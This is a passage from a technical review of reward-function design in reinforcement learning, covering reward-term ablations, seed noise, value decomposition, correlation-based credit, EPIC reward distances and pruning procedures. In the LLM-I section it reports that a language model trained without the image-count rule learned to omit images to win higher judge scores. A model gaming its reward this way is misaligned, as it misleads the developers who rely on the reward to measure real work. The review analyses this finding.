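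A reward term's effect can depend heavily on one constant, such as the slack in the efficiency penalty. Compared with no penalty, the penalty raises the BFCL score by 4.0 points with slack but lowers it by 2.6 points without slack. A researcher who tested only the version without slack could have concluded that penalising extra calls is a bad idea.

Measuring only accuracy can also hide the benefit of a length penalty. Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue (2025), in *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs*, compared combinations of rewards for models that solve competition problems. Adding a length penalty shortened the solutions. Replacing a reward for correct answers with one that also takes length into account raised accuracy slightly. The researchers plotted accuracy against solution length, including accuracy when they cut off solutions at between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Such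 a plot can show that a length penalty is useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy when solution length is unlimited.

A metric can also be too close to its maximum to show an improvement. *CycleRL* (2026) trained a controller for a self-balancing bicycle that scored 99.90% on its stability measure with the full reward. Removing the survival reward raised this to 99.99%, but the largest possible gain was only 0.10 points. The same change raised the error in following speed commands from 1.15 to 1.27 metres per second. The researchers also varied each weight from 0.1 to 5 times its normal value. The survival reward's weight hardly affected the final policy, and they concluded that this term mainly makes training faster and more stable. Removing the velocity-tracking reward lowered the stability score by 3.19 points, perhaps because a bicycle is harder to balance at low speed.

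### Testing every combination

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had only three reward terms, few enough to test every combination. A language model compared pairs of recordings of a simulated four-legged robot on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. A neural network learned to predict these preferences using one score for each criterion. The robot's reward at each step was the change in the weighted sum of these scores since the previous step.

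The researchers trained policies on each criterion alone, each pair, and all three together, with three seeds per version. They scored the results with a reward function written by an expert and published them as learning curves:

- Velocity alone stayed near zero, and stability alone did only slightly better.
- Smoothness alone taught the robot something useful, but its score levelled off at a low value.
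- Velocity and stability together did not produce any improvement.
- Adding velocity to smoothness made learning faster and raised the final score. Adding stability to smoothness made learning faster but left the final score about the same.
- All three together scored nearly twice as high as the best pair.

A robot may learn more from a preference for smoothness than from a preference for the right speed because the smoothness prompt also covers stumbling. It instructs the language model to prefer recordings with fewer or weaker stumbles, even if the robot's actions are slightly less smooth, so the term also rewards the robot for staying on its feet. The quality of the preferences may also explain the difference. The language model's smoothness rankings agreed with the corresponding part of the expert reward 98% of the time, compared with 88% for velocity and 76% for stability. The ablation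 therefore measures both how much each criterion matters and how well the language model can judge it.

The expert reward also subtracts points for abrupt actions, so smoother policies have an advantage in the evaluation. Measuring speed error separately for each combination would show how much of the benefit comes from better walking.

As in the drawer example, the losses from removing each term on its own add up to more than the full score. Removing the smoothness term eliminates almost the whole score, and removing either of the other two eliminates about half or more, so the losses total roughly twice the full score.

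Smoothness was essential, but it had the smallest weight, 0.1 on flat ground compared with 1.5 for velocity and 1.0 for stability. Policies with large smoothness weights scored poorly, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that smoothness matters less than the other two terms. But removing a term tests whether the robot needs it at all, while changing its weight tests how much works best, so a term can be essential even if its best weight is small.

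### Adding terms in one order

In *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data*, Gao, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated endoscope to travel through a model of the colon without touching the walls. They built up the reward one term at a time. The first term rewards keeping the navigation target near the centre of the camera image, the second rewards steering toward the target, and the third is a bonus of 300 when the target is almost exactly centred. The last two are a penalty for repeated unproductive movements and a small penalty for each step.

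| Rewards used | Distance from centreline (lower is better) | Safety score (higher is better) | Jerkiness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.47 ± 0.22 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 3.15 ± 0.31 |
| + direction | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 2.71 ± 0.11 |
| + success bonus | 0.76 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 2.52 ± 0.34 |
| + stability penalty | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.14 | 2.11 ± 0.26 |
| + step penalty | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 1.72 ± 0.04 |

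The direction term accounts for 0.64 of the total 0.86 improvement in the first measure, but it was added first, when there was the most room for improvement. The success bonus encourages the same centring, so it might have accounted for much of that gain if Gao and colleagues had added it first. Finding out how much would require adding the terms in a different order or doing a leave-one-out run without the direction term.

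According to the paper's text, the step penalty reduces jerkiness by 0.8, but the table shows a reduction of 0.39 for that term. The 0.8 figure is the combined effect of the last two terms, which lower jerkiness from 2.52 to 1.72.

Even 0.39 is surprising given how the step penalty works. It subtracts 0.015 from every step that isn't a success. If s is 1 on a successful step and 0 otherwise, and both terms define success the same way, then

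300s − 0.015(1 − s) = 300.015s − 0.015

The penalty therefore raises the success bonus by 0.005% and subtracts a constant 0.015 at each step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, that constant can lower the return by at most 1.5, while a single successful step adds 300. The constant could still matter indirectly, because the stability penalty applies when more than five recent rewards are zero or negative, and subtracting 0.015 could make some rewards negative. But chance is at least as likely an explanation, and the paper doesn't say how many training runs the ± figures cover.

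### Overlapping judges and a hidden gate

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-I*, trained language models to write illustrated documents by searching for images, generating them, editing them or drawing charts with code. Their reward combines three scores:

reward = 0.2 × rule + 0.5 × text judge + 0.3 × rule × image judge

The rule score checks whether the document has the requested number of images. The text judge, a language model, rates the writing and the instructions for each image. The image judge, a model that also processes images, rates the finished document. The researchers retrained a 4-billion-parameter model without each part in turn and scored each version on OpenING, a public benchmark.

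| Version | Overall score | Coherence between images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 5.11 |
| Full reward | 8.18 | 7.87 |
| No text judge | 7.85 | 7.44 |
| No image judge | 7.76 | 7.39 |
| No rule score | 4.76 | 2.34 |

Guo and colleagues found that without the rule score, training made the model worse than it had been at the start. The model learned to leave out images, which was an easier way to get high marks from the judges.

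The rule score has the smallest weight, but it also gates the image judge. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 directly and up to 0.3 through the gate, so it can add as much as the text judge, 0.5. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept the gate when they removed the rule score. If they kept the gate and set the rule score to zero, the image judge stopped contributing to the reward too. If they removed the gate as well, both judges still contributed, but nothing checked the number of images. The drop from 8.18 to 4.76 therefore can't be attributed to the counting rule alone.

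Removing either judge lowered the score by only 0.33 or 0.42 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the judges overlap, since both rate qualities such as how well an image fits its context. If so, removing one at a time may understate the value of each, as in the example with terms A and B. The researchers never removed both judges and trained on the rule score alone, so the results don't show whether each judge makes up for the loss of the other or both add little.

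*What Broke & Why* reports that Verma's search model collapsed when trained on F1 alone, which shows that at least one of the secondary reward terms mattered. Verma has not finished all the runs that remove these terms one at a time, so it isn't yet clear which of them mattered.

### An ablation that trained nothing

*Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like another reward ablation. Its "meta-reward" combines correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity of tool use. On 100 reasoning questions, the full version scored 73%. Removing efficiency gave 75%, removing either reflection or diversity gave 71%, and using correctness alone gave 73%. All these scores fall within the full version's 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points.

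The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and turned each reward component into an instruction in the prompt, such as asking the model to weigh alternative interpretations. They never calculated the reward as a number. The experiment therefore tests whether changing the instructions affects the answers, not what a model would learn if it were trained without a reward term.

This result is weak evidence even about prompts. An interval of ±9 points can't rule out an effect of several points, and a repeat of the basic test on the same questions scored about 7 points higher. The questions also didn't require tools, so an instruction about using a variety of them had little chance to make a difference.

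### How many runs the studies used

| Study | Design | Training runs reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Acrobotics* | Remove each of 11 terms | Four with the full reward, one result per removal |
| *RuN* | Remove each of three parts | One result per version |
| Chen and colleagues | Every combination of three terms | Three per version |
| Gao and colleagues | Add five terms in one order | A ± figure, number of runs not given |
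| Abdelaziz and colleagues | Remove each of five terms | One result per version |
| Guo and colleagues | Remove each of three parts | One result per version |

Seed noise is unlikely to explain the largest effects. Four runs with the full parkour reward all finished most courses, so a completion rate of 1% without the torque penalty is convincing even from a single run. Most of the differences in the tool-calling study are not convincing. In a separate experiment, Abdelaziz and colleagues changed the language model that generated their training data. The 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they described the results as within noise. If that is right, the effect of removing any one of the five reward terms is also within noise, since the largest is 6.0 points. Otherwise, their method depends on the source of its data more than they claim.

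*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the same problem in research on algorithms. When Agarwal and colleagues accounted for statistical uncertainty, several widely cited improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. One reward gave credit only for exactly correct answers. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third added a minimum reward of 0.1 for wrong answers in the right format. They trained each version with the same three seeds, which made the comparison fairer because the versions saw the training questions in the same order within each seed.

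When Jayadas and colleagues compared the models at the same length of training, the exact-match reward came last with all three seeds. Models trained with it were worst even at producing exact matches, the only thing it rewarded. If the three rewards were equally good, there would be a one-in-nine chance of the same one coming last every time, so the ranking alone isn't conclusive. The result may also not apply to other models. The paper cites a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which partial credit did worse than exact match, because the models stopped giving final answers.

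Researchers use so few seeds partly because of cost. A full run for this small model cost $120 to $140 in rented computing time. At that price, a leave-one-out test of 12 terms with five seeds per version would cost about $8,000 to $9,000.

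## Estimating a term's contribution without retraining

Leave-one-out tests are even less practical inside an automated search. Eureka trains at most 80 policies per search. If each round's winning reward had five terms, testing the full reward and the five versions with one term removed, using five seeds each, would add 30 runs per round, or 150 over five rounds. Other methods need less compute because they use data from a single training run or compare reward functions without training. None of them measures the task score without the term, so their estimates can differ from the result of actually removing it.

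### Splitting a prediction into its terms

Some critics predict the return from taking a particular action in some state and then following the current policy. This prediction is called a *Q-value*. If the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, and Qᵢ is the predicted discounted total of term i alone. The equation holds because the order of addition doesn't matter. *Value decomposition* trains a critic with one output per term, like the critic for the humanoid on a narrow path, so a designer can read each term's prediction separately.

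Suppose the robot in the running example is about to reach an obstacle. The values below are illustrative and already include the weights.

| Predicted return from | Low step | High step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Uprightness | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Power | −15 | −17 | −2 |
| Collisions | −8 | −1 | +7 |
| **Total** | **82** | **84** | **+2** |

The collision term is the smallest of the four, but it decides the choice. Without it, the low step would score higher, 90 to 85. Uprightness adds 45 either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

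MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this idea into a measure called *influence*. Ideally, a term's influence in a given state would be the distance between two actions: the one chosen by the best policy for the full reward, and the one chosen by the best policy for the reward without that term. Finding the second policy would require retraining, so they use the current critic instead. They calculate how the total Q-value changes as the action changes slightly, then repeat the calculation without term i:

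influence of term i = ‖slope of Q − slope of Q without term i‖

The double bars mean the length of the difference, since an action usually consists of several numbers. Dividing by the sum over all terms gives each term's share.

The slope can be misleading when terms favor different actions. Suppose an action is a single number a, one term's Q-value is −a², and another's is −9(a − 1)². Their sum is highest at a = 0.9. Dropping the first term would move the best action to 1, while dropping the second would move it to 0. But at 0.9 the two slopes are −1.8 and +1.8, so both terms get an influence share of 50%.

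### Diagnosing a lander and a walker

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the method on two standard simulations. In one, a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The separate predictions for most terms matched the rewards the spacecraft later earned, but the prediction for the landing bonus flattened near the end of each episode. The simulator gave the bonus many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observed changed in between. The prediction improved when the researchers added an observation of how long the spacecraft had been still.

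The critic sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash penalty, although that return can never be positive. Capping the prediction at zero made it easier to interpret but didn't change how well the spacecraft learned to land.

The other simulation is a two-legged walker on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the walker often stood still. The researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the walker made significantly more progress early on. This resembles the phased-in penalties used for Solo12 and ANYmal, but here the researchers used the critic to identify which penalty to phase in.

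For the spacecraft, the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, which suggests that the agent first learned not to crash. Once the agent flies well, it is rarely close to crashing, so a small change in action hardly affects the risk. A policy trained from scratch would still have to learn to avoid crashes, so low influence late in training doesn't show that the penalty is redundant. Several other terms had low influence throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these terms may be unnecessary or may need more attention, but only retraining could show which is true.

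Averages can also hide the moments when a term matters. In one recorded attempt by the walker, forward progress had more influence than the falling penalty except when the walker nearly fell into a pit and at the end, when it was stuck at an obstacle. A designer who looks at a term's peak influence as well as its average is less likely to dismiss a safety term.

The simplest version of the split critic performed worse than ordinary SAC, and it needed two corrections to match or slightly exceed SAC over eight tasks. With one of those corrections, training on the walker's obstacle course ran at 26 steps a second instead of 174.

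### Later uses of split critics

Later work has mostly used separate predictions to improve training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) calculates the policy update each reward term would produce on its own. Two terms conflict if their updates point more than 90 degrees apart. Across 13 robot tasks, the average number of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.15 for a quadcopter to 31 for a humanoid that walks while moving its arms.

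Their method, GCR-PPO, removes the part of a penalty's update that opposes a task term. It earned more reward than ordinary PPO on 10 of the 13 tasks, and the gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict. Splitting the critic without resolving conflicts raised reward by only 2% on average, and lowered it by 12% on two harder tasks the researchers designed. Resolving conflicts made training up to 54% slower.

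A penalty can be essential even when it opposes the task's update, so counting conflicts doesn't reliably identify terms worth deleting. For example, torque penalties often discourage the effort that a task requires, yet almost no robots finished the parkour course in *Acrobotics* when trained without one.

Other systems, like *SSR*, split the critic by groups of terms. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, handling objects and the timing of foot contacts. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) separates task success from grasping, to make predictions more reliable when a real robot's observations are noisy. Such critics can show that a group such as grasping matters to a decision, but not which term in the group is responsible.

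*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the prediction by time as well as by term. A designer could then see whether the prediction places a collision in the next second or much later.

### A pool of named terms

Value decomposition leaves the designer to decide how to use the results. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that uses estimates of each term's contribution to build the next reward function. The system keeps a *pool* of reward terms, called modules. Each module has a name, a list of inputs, a description of its purpose and code.

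A language model first analyses the task and the simulator's code, then writes four to six modules. In later rounds it reviews the training results and proposes changes of four kinds:

- add a new module;
- delete one that seems redundant or harmful;
- modify a module's code but keep its description;
- rewrite both the code and the description.

The model writes a reason for each change before it writes any code. MLREF does this three times in parallel to produce three variants of the pool, then builds a reward function from each variant and trains a policy on it.

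MLREF then discards any variant whose score is more than a set margin below the best so far and merges the modules from the rest. If two variants contain different versions of the same module, it keeps the version from the better-scoring variant. If no variant survives, MLREF rolls back to the previous pool and shows the model what failed.

All three variants start from the same pool, and the merge removes a module only if every surviving variant has deleted it. The pool can therefore collect unused modules, but each reward function uses at most five.

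### Credit from correlation

To choose those five, MLREF gives each module two kinds of credit. The first comes from the language model, which selects modules and proposes weights for them. The second comes from the latest training run, in four steps:

1. Smooth the module's reward and the task score over time, using a window of 30 steps.
2. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two curves, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in a straight-line relationship, 0 if they have no such relationship and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Repeat this with the score delayed by up to ten steps, since a reward may take time to affect performance, and keep the highest result.
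3. Do the same for the changes in each curve over 30 steps.
4. Average the two results.

MLREF also blends each credit with its value from earlier rounds to limit swings. It then converts the correlations into positive shares that add up to 1, using a formula that exaggerates differences, so a module whose correlation is 0.5 higher than another's gets about seven times the share. The final score s is the average of this share and the language model's share.

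MLREF doesn't simply pick the five highest scores, because a new module would have little chance to prove itself. It ranks modules by an *upper confidence bound*, which adds a bonus for modules it has rarely used:

rank value = s + 0.2 × √ln(U + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of times MLREF has selected this module, and U is the total number of selections across all modules. If U is 20, an unused module gets a bonus of 0.35 and one used four times gets 0.07. The bonus affects only which modules are selected. Each selected module is weighted by its score s.

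Multiplying a module's output by 100 leaves its correlation unchanged. If the language model's rating also stays the same, the weight doesn't change, and the module's effective contribution becomes 100 times as large. MLREF relies on the language model to keep the outputs on similar scales.

### What MLREF achieved

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks, giving each method about 80 training runs per search. They then trained five new policies on each final reward function. On the seven tasks they class as locomotion, MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the better competitor's, and it scored highest on four of them. Its largest gain was on opening a cabinet, where it scored 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.701 for RF-Agent.

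On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, MLREF averaged 0.708 and Eureka 0.664, although MLREF came first on only two. Much of the lead comes from one lifting task, where MLREF scored 0.930 and Eureka 0.569. Without that task, MLREF averages 0.683 and Eureka 0.674.

The researchers also removed parts of MLREF and repeated the search on three tasks. In the version without weight optimisation, the language model chose modules and weights without the credit calculation.

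| Version | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap | Average, % of full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MLREF | 12.47 ± 0.30 | 0.313 ± 0.244 | 0.987 ± 0.012 | 100 |
| No pool | 11.51 ± 0.64 | 0.085 ± 0.040 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 73.2 |
| No weight optimisation | 11.68 ± 1.14 | 0.044 ± 0.025 | 0.829 ± 0.338 | 63.9 |
| No reflection | 9.58 ± 0.55 | 0.057 ± 0.032 | 0.639 ± 0.401 | 53.3 |

The 63.9% figure depends heavily on Block Stack, where the score fell to 14% of the full version's, compared with 94% and 84% on the other two tasks. The full version's scores also varied most on Block Stack, so weight optimisation plausibly helps, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

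Even a large benefit wouldn't show that the credits are accurate, because the ablation removes the whole calculation, including the bonus for rarely used modules, and measures only whether the search finds a better reward. To test the credits, researchers could retrain without each module in turn and check whether removing the modules with the most credit hurts performance the most.

### Two terms that correlation misjudges

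A hypothetical training run shows how the credits assigned to reward terms could be wrong. Suppose the designer adds a small reward for long strides. The speed term already rewards the robot for walking faster, and its strides lengthen as it speeds up, so the new term has no effect. In contrast, the robot learns early in training to lift its feet because of the collision penalty.

| Training round | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
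|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses completed (%) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Stride length (metres) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Collision penalty | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The correlation with the completion rate is 1.00 for stride length and 0.49 for the collision penalty. Correlating the changes from one column to the next gives 1.00 and −0.70. The second figure is negative because collisions fell before the robot finished any courses. MLREF averages the two results, which gives 1.00 for stride length and −0.10 for the collision penalty. Leaving aside smoothing and delays, its formula would give stride length, the idle term, about 80 times the correlation share of the collision penalty, the useful one.

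Suppose the designer retrains the robot without each term in turn. It still completes 70% of courses without the stride reward, but only 55% without the collision penalty. Allowing for a delay doesn't solve the problem, because speed affects both the strides and the completion rate. The language model's rating might solve it, if the model rates collisions as important.

The collision penalty also looks unimportant if judged by its size. By the end of training it subtracts only 0.02 per step from a total reward of more than 1, because the robot has learned to avoid collisions. The rule in Eureka's prompt about terms that hardly change might not flag it, since the log would include the early drop, but a designer who looked only at the second half of training would see a small, constant number. Deleting the penalty could still hurt performance. In *Acrobotics*, doing so roughly halved the share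 of robots that finished the parkour course.

MLREF's prompts add to the risk because they suggest rescaling or removing terms whose values stay nearly identical, and recommend selecting modules whose values changed a lot during training.

### Comparing reward functions directly

A designer can also compare the full reward function with one that omits the term, without any training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance for such comparisons, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They developed it to check rewards learned from human data, but it applies to any two reward functions for the same task.

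EPIC first removes potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect which policy is best. It replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Suppose a designer has added shaping with a potential Φ whose average is m. The four parts of the formula then change by the following amounts:

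- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

These add up to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same C.

EPIC then calculates C for both reward functions on a sample of transitions and finds the correlation ρ (rho) between the two sets of values:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative one. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance.

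Suppose a term is uncorrelated with the rest of the reward and accounts for 1% of the variance in C. Deleting it gives a correlation of √0.99, or 0.995, and a distance of 0.05. This looks negligible, and Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return the optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other:

loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K, which is at least 1, grows if the sample underrepresents situations that the optimal policies encounter. With γ at 0.99 and a distance of 0.05, the upper limit on the loss is at least 80‖R‖. A policy that earned ‖R‖ at every step would have a return of 100‖R‖, so it could lose most of its return without violating the guarantee. *STARC* proposes STARC metrics as an alternative, which provide a lower limit on the worst-case loss as well as an upper one.

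The choice of transitions matters even more. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies almost as good as one trained on the true reward, while two others at 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor policies.

They also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from an expert, who never goes near that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, but a policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards. When the researchers measured the distance on a mix of expert and random behaviour, it rose to 0.40.

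Drawing states at random can also create impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data, which makes the distance unreliable. Hand-written formulas are less affected because they give the intended value for any input unless the code contains a mistake.

### Reward distance during a search

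*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether automated searches gradually rediscover the benchmark's own reward (the reference). The researchers ran four methods for five rounds on 14 tasks, with ten searches per task. They used EPIC to measure the distance from each round's best reward to the reference on 1,024 transitions from a competent policy.

The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But further rounds did not bring them closer. Across the 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On four tasks with simple simulated bodies, the rewards from two methods moved away from the reference, those from one stayed about the same distance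 away, and those from one moved closer.

Distance also didn't predict which rewards worked best. Its rank correlation with the task score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks. One reason may be that the reference isn't the best reward for training, so a generated reward can improve by becoming less like the reference.

A reward can change while its distance from the reference stays the same. Two rewards that are each 0.2 from the reference can be up to 0.4 from each other. Measuring the distance between successive rewards would show how much each revision changed the reward.

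Using transitions from a competent policy can also hide the importance of terms that a policy needs early in training. For example, on transitions from a robot that already opens drawers, deleting the gripper-to-handle term from Eureka's drawer reward would give a distance close to zero, although a robot trained from scratch may need that term to find the handle.

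## Pruning a reward function

Estimates made without retraining can suggest which terms to test first. But to shorten a reward function safely, a designer still has to delete terms, retrain the robot and check what got worse. *Pruning* means permanently removing terms based on these tests.

The main benefit of a reward function with fewer terms is that it is easier to tune. Testing every combination of three possible weights per term takes 531,441 training runs with 12 terms and 729 with six.

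### Backward elimination

*Backward elimination* removes one term at a time and repeats the measurements after each removal. Statisticians use the same procedure to drop variables from a regression. For a reward function, it has six steps:

1. Train several policies on the full reward to measure the average task score and the seed noise, and decide how large a loss is acceptable.
2. Remove each term in turn, retrain with several seeds and record the loss.
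3. Delete the term whose removal cost the least, provided the loss is acceptable.
4. Train the shortened reward again on new seeds, then return to step 2 with the terms that are left.
5. Stop when removing any remaining term would cost too much.
6. Train the full reward and the final short one on fresh seeds and compare them.

Repeating the measurements after each deletion keeps backward elimination from removing all the terms that overlap. Terms A and B in the earlier example had the same effect, so each looked unnecessary when removed alone. Deleting every such term at once would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.30. Backward elimination deletes only B in the first round. In the second round, it keeps A because removing it would lower the score by 0.60.

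The new seeds in step 4 correct for luck in picking the best reward. Suppose 12 shortened rewards are equally good, scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, and the designer trains each reward five times. The highest of the 12 averages will be about 3.6 points too high. If the designer used that average as the new baseline, every later removal would look more harmful than it is.

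Small losses also add up. If six deletions each lower the score by 1 point, the total loss is 6 points, although no single deletion looks serious. The designer should therefore always measure the loss against the score obtained with the original full reward, not the previous round's score.

Pruning from 12 terms to six with five seeds per version takes about 350 training runs before the final comparison, or 58 days at the four hours per run that Yang and colleagues needed. The designer can cut this to about 170 runs by not retesting the six terms whose removal clearly ruined performance in the first round, since those terms rarely become unnecessary when others are deleted.

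Backward elimination can keep two terms that would be better removed together. Suppose one term pushes a robot's body up and another pushes it down. Removing only one leaves the robot stretched or crouching, while removing both lets it walk at a natural height. Backward elimination never tries removing both, because each removal looks harmful on its own.

The final comparison matters because a search tends to pick reward functions that scored well by luck. Liu and colleagues saw this when they removed parts of MLREF, their system that can delete reward terms and roll back failed changes. The reduced systems often chose rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test.

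### A rule based on seed noise

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a pruning rule into an automated research system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly edits hyperparameters, such as network size or training length, in a program that trains spacecraft controllers. The system then checks which edits mattered, and the rule prunes the edits. The controllers learn by imitating an optimal solution instead of from a reward, so the researchers did not test the rule on reward terms.

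The rule measures every change in units of σ, the standard deviation across training runs of a fixed baseline configuration. The system resets one edited setting to its default, leaves the other edits in place and retrains.

| Result of undoing one edit | Decision |
|---|---|
| One run is worse by 1σ or more | Keep the edit |
| Otherwise, two runs average within 0.5σ of the full version | Drop the edit |
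| Two runs average better by 0.5σ or more | Drop the edit and flag a possible interaction |
| Two runs average worse by 0.5σ or more | Keep the edit as a precaution |

The system then drops all the rejected edits together and trains the pruned version on fresh seeds. It accepts this version only if it still beats the baseline by at least 2σ and meets the target for the task. Otherwise it keeps every edit.

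Jain and Linares tried this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a spacecraft has to meet another, and the score is its average final distance in metres from the target. In the second, it has to fly around a forbidden zone before docking, and the score also includes a penalty for time spent inside the zone. Lower scores are better in both, and each ± figure is a standard deviation over ten runs.

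| | Rendezvous | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Score with all edits | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Edits that mattered individually | Number of demonstrations, training length, learning rate, network width, network depth | Number of demonstrations, training length |
| Edits that did not | Batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping, activation function | Batch size, weight decay, learning rate, network width, network depth |
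| After dropping the second group | 0.192, so the system kept every edit | Met the target of 0.7 and stayed out of the zone on every seed |

In the rendezvous result, four settings seemed unnecessary when dropped one at a time, but dropping all four nearly doubled the error. The system then restored all of them. Backward elimination would instead have dropped one and retested the other three, which might have led to a shorter list.

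The docking task shows how much the noise estimate, σ, matters. The learning rate seemed important when the researchers measured σ with fewer seeds, but not after they measured σ again over ten. The network with the best single run, 0.33, averaged 0.61 over ten runs with new seeds, so they switched to a wider network, which averaged 0.38.

Measuring losses in units of the baseline's σ can hide large ones, however. In the rendezvous task, the baseline's standard deviation is 37 times the finished controller's. Half of the baseline's σ is 0.13 metres, which is more than the finished controller's error, so undoing an edit could more than double the error and the edit would still count as idle. Dropping all four edits lost only 0.35σ, but that is 13 times the finished controller's own standard deviation. The pruned version also still beat the baseline by almost 15σ, so the four edits can only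 have been kept because of the task target.

A designer who adapts the rule to reward terms should measure σ on policies trained with the full reward, since that is the version to preserve. The designer should also use more runs. If the full and reduced rewards have equal noise, the designer has about a one-in-five chance of deleting a term whose removal truly lowers performance by 1σ. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.5σ takes about 63 runs per version by the formula Verma uses.

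### Starting with a short reward

A designer can start with a short reward and add terms only when the robot needs them, instead of pruning a long one. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) did this for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. They used fewer than ten terms for walking and noted that earlier humanoid rewards often had more than 20.

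Long rewards remain in use. The 2026 study *Shape Your Body* trained walking policies with 23 terms. The table compares the two.

| Purpose | Short reward | 23-term reward |
|---|---|---|
| Following commands | Forward and sideways speed, turning speed | The same |
| Staying up | Alive bonus, upright torso | Two alive bonuses, plus penalties on tilt, rocking, vertical speed, body acceleration and wrong height |
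| Posture | Default pose | Default pose |
| Feet | Height of the swinging foot, parallel feet, no crossing | Air time, both feet in the air, slipping, downward foot speed |
| Smoothness | Change in the network's output | The same, plus sudden changes in that rate |
| Effort and joint limits | None | Torque, power, joint speed, joint acceleration, two kinds of joint limit |
| Self-collision | None | Number of collisions |

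With the short reward, both robots learned to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Training included rough ground, varying friction and mass, and pushes every few seconds. The researchers also ran the policies on real robots. They report that using fewer terms let them try many settings quickly, and that nearly the same reward worked for both robots and with three learning algorithms.

But the study did not ablate any of the reward terms. Its experiments varied the learning algorithm's settings, such as the discount factor and the number of updates, and kept the reward fixed. It also didn't train the same robots with a 20-term reward. So the study shows that a short reward can be enough, but not that each of its terms is necessary or that the omitted terms would have made no difference. Most of the gain in speed probably came from the learning algorithm, since PPO was much slower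 with the same reward.

Other parts of the system also serve some of the purposes of extra reward terms. Training episodes end when anything other than a foot touches the ground, which discourages some of the same behaviour as a collision penalty. The researchers add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to encourage a symmetrical walk, and they set the range of each joint's commands from its physical limits. All the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer.

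Good data can also replace reward terms. *OmniRetarget* (2025) describes humanoids that learned to carry objects and climb by copying human movements, with only five reward terms. Earlier work added many terms, such as rewards for foot contact time, to make up for errors in the recorded movements. *OmniRetarget* cleans up the recordings before training, which leaves fewer errors for reward terms to correct.

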